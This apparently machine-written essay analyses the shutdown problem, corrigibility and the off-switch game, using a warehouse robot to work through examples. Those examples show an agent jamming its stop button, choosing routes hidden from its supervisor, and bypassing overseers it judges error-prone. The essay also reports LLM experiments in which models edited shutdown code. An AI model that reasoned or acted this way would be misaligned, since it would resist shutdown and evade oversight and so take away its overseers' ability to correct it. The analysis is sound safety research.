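# Whether corrigibility and deference to shutdown require modeling the overseer

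## The shutdown problem and what it means to model an overseer

The shutdown problem is how to design an artificial agent that stops when a person tells it to, does nothing to prevent or cause that command, and otherwise does its job well. AI safety researchers study it as a small part of the larger question of how to build a capable system that leaves people able to correct it. A system's overseer is the person or group entitled to stop, correct or redirect it. The stop signal is the physical or digital event that serves as the command, such as a button going down or a message arriving on a network port.

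Proposed solutions differ in how much the system must know about its overseer. In some designs, the system reasons about what the overseer wants and treats the stop signal as evidence of it. Others don't model the overseer and instead change the system's utilities, learning rule or time horizon. If a design of the second kind can work, a machine could stop on command while knowing almost nothing about people, and some researchers think this ignorance would make it safer.

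### Why an agent has a reason to stay on

An agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Its policy is the rule that determines which action it takes in each situation, and its world model is what it uses to predict the results of an action. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, weighted by how probable the action makes each outcome. An expected-utility maximiser takes the action with the highest expected utility.

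Suppose a warehouse robot's utility is the number of crates it moves in a shift, and it has a red button that cuts its motors. It moves 100 crates in an undisturbed shift, but there is a 20% chance that the supervisor presses the button halfway through, which leaves the total at 50. If the robot leaves the button alone, it can expect to move 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 50 = 90 crates. If it jams the button, it loses enough time to move two crates but is certain to work the rest of the shift, so it moves 98. The robot therefore jams the button, and would do so as long as the lost time amounted to fewer than ten crates. This result doesn't require the robot to fear death, and the same reasoning would apply if its goal were sweeping floors or proving theorems.

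*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) claims that an agent with almost any utility function can attain more utility by continuing to operate, and so has an incentive to prevent its own shutdown. An obvious fix is to give the agent some utility for shutting down on command. The paper proves that this fix is sensitive to the amount of utility given. If the amount is too low, the agent will still give up utility elsewhere to keep the shutdown button from being pressed. If it is too high, the agent will give up utility elsewhere to get the button pressed, and an agent that cannot reach the button might deliberately cause harm so that its programmers press it.

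Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, gives a version that does not assume a utility function. The agent can leave the button alone and expect a press with probability *g*, try to prevent a press and lower the probability to *f*, or try to cause a press and raise it to *h*. Under six conditions, an agent that prefers the outcome with the button unpressed will reliably choose to prevent a press, and one that prefers the outcome with it pressed will reliably choose to cause one. Most of the conditions are hard to give up in a useful agent, which must, for example, think one step ahead. The condition that the agent does not care, for its own sake, whether it has tampered with the button is more open to dispute.

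Thorstad (2026) objects to the informal argument in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Staying on may serve one goal, but an agent can have many, and "respect what people ask of me" might be among them. We can't infer what the agent will do without assumptions about the contents and weights of all its goals. He makes a similar point about Thornley's indifference to tampering, since an agent that cares about human preferences would distinguish between ignoring a request and honouring it. Both objections seem right, but they assume that the agent's goals involve people. An agent can hardly respect a preference it cannot represent, so the original argument still largely applies to a system forbidden to model people.

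Experiments on language models have found that some resist shutdown, but the cause is disputed. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter and colleagues, 2026) reports that some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism up to 97% of the time, despite an explicit instruction not to. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* traced the resistance of one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to a misguided attempt to finish what it took to be its main task. The model stopped resisting once the prompt said that complying with shutdown came first. That explanation fits the crate sum, in which the robot stays on only for the sake of the crates. Rates are now low when models can check a signature on the shutdown request. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models in three settings and found overall non-compliance between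 0.8% and 3.6%.

### Corrigibility and shutdownability

Soares and colleagues ask for more than a working off switch. They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction, including at least these:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least to notify the programmers.
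4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it builds new subsystems or modifies itself.

Thornley's shutdown problem is narrower than corrigibility. His agent must shut down when someone presses the button, must not try to prevent or cause the press, and must otherwise pursue its goals competently. He notes that corrigibility also requires the agent to repair the button, accept changes to its own architecture, and keep doing all this after it modifies itself. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) still uses the narrow definition, with the same three parts in nearly the same words. Thorstad drops the rule against causing shutdown, suggesting that an agent about to do catastrophic damage perhaps ought to encourage it.

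Shutdownability is the narrow property of stopping on command without trying to prevent or cause the stop. Corrigibility is broader and also covers honesty towards the overseer and the upkeep of safety measures. The difference matters here because corrigibility refers to people much more than shutdownability does. A button press is a physical event, so an engineer can write a rule about it without mentioning anyone's mind. Deception is an effect on what somebody believes, so a rule against it must refer to the programmers' beliefs, although it does not follow at once that the *system* must represent those beliefs in order to obey. The requirement on broken safety measures is mixed, because repairing a switch involves only hardware, while notifying somebody requires a person to notify, or at least an address to send the notice to.

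Thornley first calls an agent shutdownable if it shuts down when *we want* it to, a condition that refers to human wants. He then observes that a button would secure this if it always worked, always stayed within our control and the agent always responded to it. This takes people out of the specification, because the overseer decides when to press the button and the agent only has to respond. People still matter in one way, however, because a capable agent could break even this narrow rule by manipulating them. Soares and colleagues list psychologically manipulating the programmers into not pressing the button among the ways an agent might avoid shutdown, along with disabling the shutdown code, physically blocking the button and building new agents without one.

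### Four grades of overseer model

The warehouse robot could represent the source of its stop signal at four levels of detail, each making different behaviour possible, so asking only whether these designs model the overseer is too coarse.

At grade one the robot has no representation of the switch. Its world model covers crates, shelves and battery charge, and when the supervisor hits the button the motors lose power. Thornley's example is MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which does not know that people can turn it off and could do nothing about it if it did. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) lists this as one of the standard approaches and calls it ignorance, since an agent unaware of human oversight should not act against it. The robot may still stack crates in front of the button, but only by accident. The protection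 lasts only as long as the robot remains ignorant, and a robot that learns about its surroundings will eventually have data showing that its shifts tend to end near the button.

At grade two, the world model includes the button and the fact that the motors stop when it is pressed, but it does not distinguish a press by a supervisor from one by a falling crate. This is enough for a designer to write a rule such as "when the button is down, lower the forks and halt", and it is also enough for some kinds of resistance. Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes a robot dog controlled by a language model and assigned to patrol a room containing a big red button labeled "DOG SHUTDOWN". In 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones, the language model saw a person press the button and took steps to prevent the shutdown, such as editing the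 code that carried it out. A language model holds a great deal of information about people, but this resistance requires none of it, only the knowledge that pressing the button runs code that cuts the power.

A robot at grade three also has a statistical forecast of when the button will be pressed. Soares and colleagues write this as *p(o; a)*, the probability of making observation *o* (a press, say) after taking action *a*. Thornley's *f*, *g* and *h* are forecasts of the same kind, and he stresses that they represent the agent's own beliefs. So the formal results on why agents resist shutdown assume grade three and nothing beyond it.

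Forecasting alone can produce behaviour that looks cunning. Suppose a robot's log shows half as many presses of the shutdown button on days when it takes the aisle behind the tall racking. The racking hides the robot from the supervisor's desk, but the log doesn't record where the desk is or what the supervisor can see. A robot that maximises crates will still take the hidden aisle, even if it is somewhat longer, because it predicts fewer presses there. Soares and colleagues define their example of a manipulative action similarly, as one that serves the agent's ordinary goal less well but makes a press less likely. They add that the definition fits some innocent actions too, such as taking extra trouble to make a new subagent corrigible, which may reassure the programmers and so make a press less likely. A robot that only forecasts presses can't distinguish hiding a fault from fixing it,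 because both can reduce the chance of a press.

At grade four, the robot models the supervisor as a person who presses the button for reasons. She has seen a pallet lean, believes it will fall and wants nobody under it. According to Thorstad, a request to shut down is then a credible signal that carrying on may turn out badly, so an agent that updates on it may come to prefer stopping. In the off-switch game, a one-round model in which a robot may act, switch itself off or wait for a human who can switch it off, the robot defers because of this kind of inference. The same model of the supervisor is equally useful for avoiding shutdown, since a robot that knows what she is worried about also knows what to show her to stop her worrying.

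At grade four, the system has an overseer model in the full sense, meaning that it internally represents the overseer's beliefs, wants or choices. Such a model can be hard to spot in the mathematics. Dable-Heath and colleagues, for example, fold the human into the environment as a fixed strategy, so she no longer appears as a player in the game. Their robots still model her as a person, because they have a belief about how likely she is to act rationally on her preferences.

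None of the four grades concerns what the *designer* knows. The engineer who put the red button at elbow height had thought about frightened people in a hurry. She may have watched supervisors for a month, found that one press in twenty was a mistake, and set the restart delay to forty seconds to allow for this. The robot stores only the delay, and it cannot use that number to infer how the supervisors behave or to plan around them. A robot that learned the delay by watching the supervisors itself might behave the same way on the floor, but it would have gained knowledge it could use for other purposes. Most designs without an overseer model still depend on the designer's understanding of people.

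### The case for keeping people out

Kumar and Garrabrant, two safety researchers, make the general case for such a division in their 2019 essay *Thoughts on Human Models*. They use "human models" to mean models that a system learns from what people say, do or approve of, as well as models that imitate human thinking. A ban on human models would forbid the system to learn or use representations of people's minds or behaviour. Grade four plainly breaks this rule, but grade three is harder to classify. One of Kumar and Garrabrant's examples of a human model is an accurate predictor of people's yes-or-no approval of described outcomes. A forecast of button presses that depends on what the robot has just done comes close to this, since each press can be read as a "no". A timetable of when the button goes down each evening would be easier to defend.

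Their first argument is about audits. Suppose an advanced system designs a mass transit network for a new city, and its plans look good when its builders test it on made-up cities. If the system has no model of people, the fact that a plan looks good is decent evidence that it is good. If the system does model people, the plan may look good partly because it fits what reviewers tend to approve, which makes the review less independent. Leaving out human models does not remove the problem entirely, because engineers who keep rejecting odd-looking versions of the system also slowly select for versions that fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this outside pressure to be much weaker than a search inside the system that aims directly at approval.

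The argument also applies to shutdown, where the overseer's decision whether to press the button is an audit. A supervisor who watches the robot for an hour and sees no reason to stop it learns something about its work, but she learns much less if the robot chooses its routes based on what makes her press the button. On this reasoning, the audit becomes less informative starting with the forecast at grade three, before the robot has any representation of her mind.

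According to the argument from bugs, the first advanced system will probably differ somewhat from its intended design, so ideally every nearby design would be safe too. If an error flips the sign of the objective, a system that solves abstract puzzles will solve them badly, but a system with a detailed model of what people value could search for what they would most hate. Kumar and Garrabrant claim that the very worst outcomes depend on information about people, so a system without that information is less likely to cause those outcomes by mistake.

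They treat manipulation as a special case, writing that "human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space." A good psychological model, such as one at grade four, can reveal the mistakes overseers are likely to make and the loopholes they are likely to miss. It takes only a small change to go from using the model to serve the overseers to using it to get around them.

These arguments rest on plausibility rather than measurements, and Kumar and Garrabrant say they are not meant to be decisive. They also give counterarguments. It is hard to specify a useful task in a complex domain without drawing on what people want, human models may perform better, and even abstract tasks leak a little information about the people who set them. Still, they count the formulation of safely interruptible agents, whose learned behaviour is not biased by past interruptions, among existing work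 that needs no human modelling, along with impact measures and some forms of containment. They want to see much more of this work, and they think designers should decide early whether to model humans, because human modelling is worth doing only if it is done very well.

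## The off-switch game and deference from uncertainty

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes when a robot that reasons about its human overseer will defer to her. The robot works for her but isn't sure what she wants.

This robot's goal is to maximise the human's utility, whereas the earlier warehouse robot's goal involved only crates. The human cannot write down her utility function correctly, as is usual when people give objectives to complex systems, so the robot starts with some uncertainty about it.

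### The three moves

The robot has a particular action in mind and moves first. It has three options:

1. It can act at once, without giving the human a say. Disabling the off switch is one way to do this.
2. It can wait, which means telling the human what it proposes and letting her either allow the action or switch the robot off.
3. It can switch itself off.

Let *U* be what the action is worth to the human. She knows *U*, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. Switching the robot off is worth 0, whether she or the robot does it. Acting immediately yields *U*, and waiting for her decision yields *U* if she allows the action and 0 if she doesn't.

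Suppose the warehouse robot could clear away a row of half-empty pallets. If the supervisor wants the floor space, clearing them is worth 10 to her. If she is keeping the pallets for a collection that afternoon, clearing them is worth −10 to her. The robot puts the chance that she wants the space at 0.6. Acting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off has a value of 0. Suppose instead that the robot waits, and that the supervisor is rational, meaning she allows the action exactly when it is good for her. The expected value of waiting is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

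Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the incentive to wait, Δ, as the value of waiting minus the value of the better alternative. Here Δ is 6 − 2 = 4. If the robot jammed its button and cleared the row anyway, it would give up 4 units of the value it is trying to maximise.

### Why waiting for a rational human is never worse

The general result needs one more piece of notation. Let π(*U*) be the probability that the human allows an action worth *U*, and let E stand for an average over the robot's beliefs. Then

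Δ = E[π(*U*) *U*] − max{E[*U*], 0}.

A rational human has π = 1 when *U* is zero or more and π = 0 when it is negative, so the robot keeps all the gains and suffers none of the losses. Waiting is better than acting by the expected losses she prevents, 0.4 × 10 = 4 in the example, and better than switching off by the expected gains she allows, 0.6 × 10 = 6. Δ is the smaller of these two amounts. Neither can be negative, so waiting for a rational human is never worse than the alternatives. If the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, both amounts are positive and waiting is strictly best. This is Theorem 1 of the paper.

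The theorem holds even for a very confident robot, although its incentive to defer becomes small. Neth (2025) illustrates this in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* with an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. An AI assistant must decide whether to book its user an expensive hotel. The hotel's value to her could be anything from −40 to 60, with every value equally likely. Booking outright has an expected value of 10, and asking first has an expected value of 18. If the range is instead −10 to 90, so that the assistant is 90% sure she wants the hotel, the expected values are 40 for booking and 40.5 for asking.

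Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their reasoning to a theorem about the value of information. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent never expects to do worse by learning something before it chooses if it maximises expected utility, is certain to update its beliefs by the standard rule of conditional probability, and loses no utility in getting the information. The basic reason is that it can ignore what it learns and choose as it would have anyway. In the off-switch game, the information is a rational supervisor's answer, which reveals whether *U* is positive or negative.

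One difference, as Neth points out, is that an agent that learns something still gets to choose afterwards, whereas a robot that waits must do what the human decides. This doesn't matter with a rational human, because the robot would have chosen the same thing after hearing her answer, but it matters a great deal with a human who makes mistakes.

### Replacing the supervisor with a coin toss

Suppose the supervisor decides by tossing a weighted coin, allowing the robot's proposal with probability 0.6 whatever it is worth to her. Waiting now yields 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2. Acting still yields 2, so the robot should clear the row of pallets without waiting.

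Changing the coin's odds wouldn't help. If the chance of permission is *p* regardless of the action's value, waiting yields *p* × E[*U*] + (1 − *p*) × 0. This is a weighted average of the robot's payoffs from acting and from switching off, so it can't exceed the larger of the two. Waiting ties with acting if permission is certain, with switching off if shutdown is certain, and with both if the action's expected value is zero.

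Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this argument to explain why their model gives the human a decision of her own. If the robot treats her as an ordinary part of the environment, her decision becomes a chance event with fixed odds, and the robot no longer has a positive reason to wait. They compare the remaining cases, where waiting only ties with another option, to the results of Soares and colleagues, whose compensated utilities can at best make a robot indifferent to its off switch.

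The rational supervisor also allows the proposal with probability 0.6, because that is how likely it is to be good. Over many such proposals, a log of button presses would look the same whether she was deciding carefully or tossing the coin. Waiting is worth 6 if she decides carefully and 1.2 if she tosses the coin, and the whole difference comes from *which* proposals she stops. A robot that only forecasts how often she presses the button, without linking a press to the value of the action it would stop, will calculate that waiting is worth 1.2 and act.

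The robot's deference in this design therefore depends on its model of the overseer. Uncertainty about the objective is necessary but not enough, since the robot facing the coin is just as unsure about *U* as the robot facing the rational supervisor. Uncertainty changes the robot's behaviour only when somebody's choice can reduce it, because an agent that cannot learn anything more about its objective can replace its uncertainty with an average and behave exactly as before.

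The same point distinguishes a human's press from an accidental shutdown. Suppose bad wiring in the warehouse creates a 0.4 chance that a power cut will stop the robot before it starts on the pallets. Fitting a backup battery would raise the robot's expected value from 1.2 to 2, a gain of 0.8. The robot has the same reason to protect itself against a press that is unrelated to the action's value. But if the press comes from a rational supervisor, the robot should be willing to give up as much as 4 to keep the button connected.

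An overseer who always says yes gives the robot no information about whether an action is good, even if she has thought about the matter. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a robot arm whose sensors have found that a shelf bracket is about to give way. The operator can't see this and puts the chance of a hazard at 0.3. A safe retrieval is worth 430 to her and a hazardous one −840, so she expects a gain of 49 and would let the arm go ahead even if it asked. Asking carries a penalty of 100, so the arm doesn't ask and carries out the dangerous grasp. If the operator understood that the arm asks only when it has found a hazard, she would stop it, and the pair would gain 96 on average compared with never asking. The off-switch game is a special case of Tong's model, and in both the robot needs to believe that the human's answer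 will depend on whether the action is good.

### Humans who make mistakes

Real supervisors are sometimes distracted or misinformed. Let *e* be the probability that the supervisor gives the wrong answer, either by stopping a good action or by allowing a bad one. Waiting then yields 0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10, or 6 − 10*e*. Acting yields 2, so the robot stops deferring once *e* exceeds 0.4.

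| Robot's move | If the action is worth +10 (probability 0.6) | If it is worth −10 (probability 0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a rational supervisor | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Wait for one who errs 20% of the time | 8 | −2 | 4 |
| Wait for a coin that gives permission 60% of the time | 6 | −6 | 1.2 |

The threshold of 0.4 is also the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts. The two are equal whenever the possible gain and loss are equal. If the robot then leans towards acting with confidence *q*, waiting beats acting as long as *e* is below 1 − *q*, so the robot defers while the supervisor is less likely to be mistaken than it is. A robot that is 99% sure will therefore bypass a supervisor who errs 2% of the time.

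The robot stops deferring at the same value of *e*, 0.4, at which it would start overruling the supervisor if it could hear her answer and then decide for itself. Below 0.4, a "no" would persuade it that clearing the pallets was a bad idea. Above 0.4, it would still expect the action to do more good than harm after hearing "no". Neth's distinction between learning and deferring begins to matter at this threshold.

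At the extreme, the robot knows exactly what the action is worth. Waiting then yields π(*U*) × *U*. If *U* is positive, this is less than the *U* it would get by acting, unless the human is certain to allow the action. If *U* is negative, it is less than the 0 it would get by switching off, unless she is certain to press the button. Waiting is therefore never strictly better, and it ties with the best alternative only if the human is certain to choose correctly. A robot that knows clearing the pallets is worth 10 to a supervisor who errs 5% of the time gets 9.5 by waiting and 10 by acting. If it knows that clearing them is worth −10 to her, it switches itself off. The danger arises only when *U* is positive, because the robot is then sure it is right to act and sees the switch as a source of error.

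*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* proves that any penalty for asking breaks the tie, so a robot with no uncertainty about the human's utility will never defer, however rational she is. In each of the paper's 1,000 simulations, a robot received 30 noisy judgements about which of two options a human preferred. A robot that kept only a single best estimate of her utility, as a standard neural network would, never deferred. The paper concludes that even a rough account of uncertainty is better than none.

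### Weighing information against random stops

The second theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expresses the balance between the robot's uncertainty and the human's mistakes in one formula. It assumes that the robot's belief about *U* follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ². Then

Δ = σ² E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| Pr(*C*).

Here π′ is the slope of π. It measures the human's sensitivity to value, meaning how much her chance of allowing an action rises as the action becomes more valuable. *C* is the event that she overrides the robot's best guess, by stopping an action it expected to be good or allowing one it expected to be bad. |μ| Pr(*C*) is the expected value lost if these overrides came at random. The robot waits when the variance of its belief about the action's value, multiplied by her average sensitivity, exceeds this expected loss. If her average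 sensitivity is zero or negative, the robot never has a positive incentive to wait.

The value of waiting, E[π(*U*) *U*], equals the covariance of *U* and π(*U*) plus the product of their averages. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. When *U* is normally distributed, the covariance equals σ² times the average slope of π, which gives the first part of the formula. Subtracting the value of the best alternative from the product of the averages gives the loss from random stops.

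The normal distribution is needed only to convert the covariance to a slope, so the same equation applies to the pallets if the covariance is left as it is. For the rational supervisor, the covariance is 4.8 and the loss from random stops is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. Subtracting gives the Δ of 4 found earlier. For the coin, the covariance is zero and the loss is the same, so Δ is −0.8.

If the robot's belief about an action's value is normally distributed, its incentive to defer shrinks as it learns. With a rational human and an action whose expected value is 2, Δ is about 3.0 when the robot's standard deviation is 9.8, as in the pallet example. Halving the standard deviation reduces Δ to about 1.1, and at a standard deviation of 1 it is below 0.01. Δ never becomes negative with a rational human, but when it is this small, a very small rate of human error is enough to make it negative.

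Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model the human as "noisily rational", meaning that she errs mostly when little is at stake. She allows an action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/β)), where β measures how erratic she is. Her choices approach perfect rationality as β approaches zero and a fair coin toss as β approaches infinity. With β = 10, she would misjudge the pallets about 27% of the time, and waiting would be worth about 3.3, so the robot would still defer.

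Their example of a case where a robot should not defer is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car is nearly certain what it ought to do, and it would learn almost nothing from the toddler pressing a big red off switch. Most people would agree with the car, but the same calculation would also lead it to ignore an adult whom it wrongly regards as a toddler. *Should Robots be Obedient? (2017)* proves a related result, that the best-performing robot obeys blindly if and only if the human is rational.

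### Arbitrary beliefs and lopsided errors

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) drops the assumptions of normal distributions and a noisily rational human, which simplify the algebra but are not especially realistic. Since the human has only two choices, a mistake always means picking the worse one. The paper therefore represents a fallible human as a player who is always rational but whose utility function may be flipped, so that she wants the opposite of what is good for her. The game can then be analysed with the standard tools of game theory.

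On their account the robot needs just five numbers: the probability that the action is good, the average gain if it is good, the average loss if it is bad, and the human's chance of choosing correctly in each of those cases. Waiting beats acting when the harm she can be expected to prevent exceeds the benefit she can be expected to block:

P(bad) × P(she stops it | bad) × average loss > P(good) × P(she stops it | good) × average gain.

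The supervisor's two kinds of error affect the robot's choice differently. Suppose she stops every bad action but also stops some good ones. Waiting is then worth 6 times the share of good actions she allows, and the robot will keep waiting for her decision until she is stopping two thirds of them. Now suppose she never stops a good action but misses some bad ones. Waiting is then never worse than acting, because even if she misses them all, the robot does what it would have done without asking. In the pallet example, needless stops can therefore lead the robot to bypass its supervisor, while inattention alone gives it no reason to, as long as asking doesn't itself lower the payoff.

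*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty* objects that a human who minimises her own utility is unrealistic, and that the robot in this version doesn't learn her preferences from her behaviour. The objection about learning is fair, but the one about realism seems weaker, because a human with two options minimises her utility whenever she picks the worse one, even if she isn't trying to harm herself.

A more serious limitation is that the formula multiplies the supervisor's average accuracy by the average stake. This is correct only if her accuracy doesn't vary with the stake among good actions or among bad ones. Suppose good actions are equally likely to be worth 1 or 19, and the supervisor allows all those worth 19 but only a random half of those worth 1. She always stops bad actions. Her accuracy on good actions averages 75%, so the value of waiting calculated from the five numbers is 0.6 ×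 0.75 × 10 = 4.5. The true value is 5.85, because she makes mistakes only on actions worth 1. The result of Wängberg and colleagues is therefore not fully general, although their five numbers work well for the pallets, where every good action is worth the same.

### The price of too much uncertainty

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn against making a robot as uncertain as possible so that it will defer. They consider a designer who builds a robot for unknown customers, knows roughly how preferences vary among them, and expects the robot to receive a noisy signal of what its own customer wants. The designer could program the robot to distrust that signal. In their calculations, this strengthens the robot's incentive to wait, but the robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches what the evidence supports.

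In the pallet example, the loss comes from making the robot less confident than the evidence warrants. Suppose the evidence supports a 0.9 chance that the supervisor wants the space, and she errs 20% of the time. Acting is worth 8 and waiting is worth 7, so a well-calibrated robot acts. A robot programmed to put the chance at only 0.6 values waiting at 4 and acting at 2, so it waits and loses one unit of value on average. A designer who doubted the 0.9 figure might think that loss worth accepting.

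Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that, for a given incentive to wait, the loss of value grows with the number of actions available to the robot. The robot must choose one to propose, and if it knows almost nothing about the human's preferences, it cannot tell which is worth her attention. They conclude that an overconfident robot will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. *The Veto Variable* (2026) likewise calls for calibrated uncertainty, along with a model that treats the human's interventions as sufficiently rational signals of the objective.

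Their model also makes the off switch the robot's only source of information about what the human wants. A robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs from that source and then decide for itself whether to go ahead.

### How little the robot must know about the human

None of these results requires a detailed model of the supervisor's psychology. The robot doesn't need to know why she wants the floor space, what she believes about the afternoon's collection or how she would react to a lie. The equations represent her only through π, which relates an action's value to her probability of allowing it. For the pallets, this amounts to two numbers, the probability of a press if clearing them would be good and the probability if it would be bad.

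If those two probabilities are equal, a press carries no information about the action's value, and the robot has no positive reason to wait. To have one, it must believe that presses are more likely when the action is bad. How strong this correlation must be depends on how confident the robot already is. If it expects the action to be worth exactly zero, any correlation in the right direction is enough. Otherwise the correlation must be strong enough that a press would change its decision, which for the pallets means an error rate below 0.4.

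This small amount of knowledge reverses the incentive in the earlier example, where a robot that maximised crates had reason to hide from the supervisor's desk in the aisle behind the tall racking. A robot playing the off-switch game would calculate that hiding is worth 2 and staying in view is worth 6.

The mathematics doesn't require the press to come from a person. A load sensor that trips when a shelf is about to collapse also correlates with the value of adding another crate, and the robot would have the same reason to leave it connected. In the off-switch game, however, the value is value *to the human*, and the press correlates with it because of how she chooses. Even a crude π represents how the overseer chooses, so it counts as an overseer model, and a strict ban on human models would exclude it.

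The robot cannot learn from a record of button presses alone whether the human presses the button because an action is bad. A careful supervisor and a coin toss can produce the same record, so the robot needs independent evidence of which actions were good to tell them apart. Without that evidence, the designer must assume that the presses depend on whether the action is bad, and the robot's deference will depend on whether that assumption is right. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that even a correct belief that the human is rational may not be enough to make the robot defer when the two have different information.

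## When the model of the overseer is wrong or incomplete

In the off-switch game, the robot's deference depends on its model of the human. If that model is wrong, the robot may go ahead when the human has good reason to stop it. Pressing the switch may not correct the error, because the robot uses the same model to interpret each press.

### A sign error in the reward

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) constructs several cases in which the model of the overseer is wrong or incomplete. CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a family of models that includes the off-switch game. These models are also called assistance games.

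In Carey's version, the human recommends an action at each step and the robot decides whether to take it. The robot's formula for her reward has one unknown, θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Only she knows its value. Carey adds a 10% chance that the formula contains a sign error, and the robot doesn't account for this possibility.

The robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. A robot with the sign error calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ, which is 2 or 54. Both are greater than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human recommends. In 5% of cases the robot has the error and θ is 1, and the loss of 50 lowers the game's expected value by 2.5. The other cases can add at most 1.45, so the human would do better never to start the robot.

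Now suppose that after choosing the risky action, the robot reaches a point where the human can order it to shut down, which is worth 0. A sound robot would take the order as evidence that θ is 1. The faulty robot carries on because its formula values continuing at 2 or 54. Since stopping is never the best choice by that formula, the robot can only explain her order as one of the random mistakes it assumes she makes less than 1% of the time. The robot has the right probabilities for θ and is right that she is rational, but it is wrong about what a rational person in her position would want.

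Carey compares this robot with one hard-coded to stop when told. The human can now recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the robot takes the risky one anyway. A sound robot earns her 1 and a faulty one earns her 0, so the game's expected value is 0.9. But if the faulty robot can find a route that avoids the point where she could stop it, it takes that route and the loss of 50 returns. It has the same model of the overseer that failed to make the first robot obey, so it expects that she might order a shutdown by mistake and tries to avoid receiving the order.

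Some errors would also get past a check designed to catch them. Carey discusses a safeguard from *Should Robots be Obedient?* in which the robot obeys for a trial period while testing how well its model predicts the human's orders. If the predictions are poor, it keeps obeying permanently. Suppose the robot's software gives shutting down and some harmful action the same label. Whenever the human orders a shutdown, the robot records the label it predicted, so its model passes with a perfect score. After the trial, the robot chooses that label for itself and performs the harmful action every time.

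These examples don't contradict the theorems of the previous section, which assume that the robot's beliefs about the human's reward are correct. Carey objects that people want a shutdown button for when such assumptions fail. He would prefer a small module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that can override a robot whose prior, reward formula and action labels may all contain errors. The robot must also have no incentive to remove the module.

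### Answers that may mislead

Deference can also fail without a programming error. In Neth's hotel example, the assistant was 90% sure its user wanted the hotel, and the expected value was 40 for booking it and 40.5 for asking first. If her answer is misleading with probability ε, perhaps because a noisy line garbles it or she is deceiving herself about what she wants, the expected value of asking falls to 40.5 − 41ε. The assistant then books without asking once ε exceeds about 1.2%.

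This threshold is far below the assistant's own 10% chance of being wrong because the assistant loses much more from a mistaken refusal than it gains from a correct one. A good booking is worth 45 on average, and a bad one loses only 5.

The assistant might well be right to book, and Neth accepts that its reasoning looks fine if its prior (its beliefs before it hears from her) is reasonable. But designers made the assistant uncertain about the reward function because they could not write down the correct one, and he sees no reason to think a correct prior over reward functions is easier to write. If her answers can mislead the assistant, its deference depends on that prior. Designers could try to make the assistant ignore the possibility of misleading answers, but it would then do badly at tasks that require an accurate view of people, such as the negotiation game Diplomacy.

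Neth also doubts that real agents would meet the conditions of Good's theorem on the value of information. Updating exactly by conditional probability is computationally intractable in general, and an agent that knows it is a physical system should allow for faults in its own updating. If it gives any probability to such a fault, there will be some situation in which it maximises expected utility by refusing free information. A cautious designer might prefer an agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes instead of maximising expected utility, but such an agent can also refuse information, because the information might mislead it.

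These points about updating seem less damaging than the one about misleading answers. They show that an agent will refuse information in *some* situation, which need not involve a shutdown, whereas an error rate just above 1% would stop the assistant from deferring in an ordinary booking. Neth responds to the objection that failures might be rare by noting that nobody has shown they are, and that a single failure could be irreversible. That is a good reply to anyone claiming a guarantee, but a designer would still not know how often this kind of agent would fail.

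### A rational human who sees different things

In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, the human is perfectly rational, the assistant shares her payoff, and both know the rules. The assistant still sometimes bypasses her, because each can see something the other can't.

In the main example, a user wants an assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether the code it generated is legacy code, which works only on 1.0, or modern code, which works only on 2.0. The four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code has a payoff of 0, and running it has the following payoffs.

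| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user has to decide without knowing whether the code is legacy or modern. She refuses on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agrees on version 2.0, where it is worth 2 on average. The expected payoff is 1 if the assistant always asks, and 1.75 if it runs legacy code immediately and asks only about modern code. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* reports that no other pair of strategies does as well.

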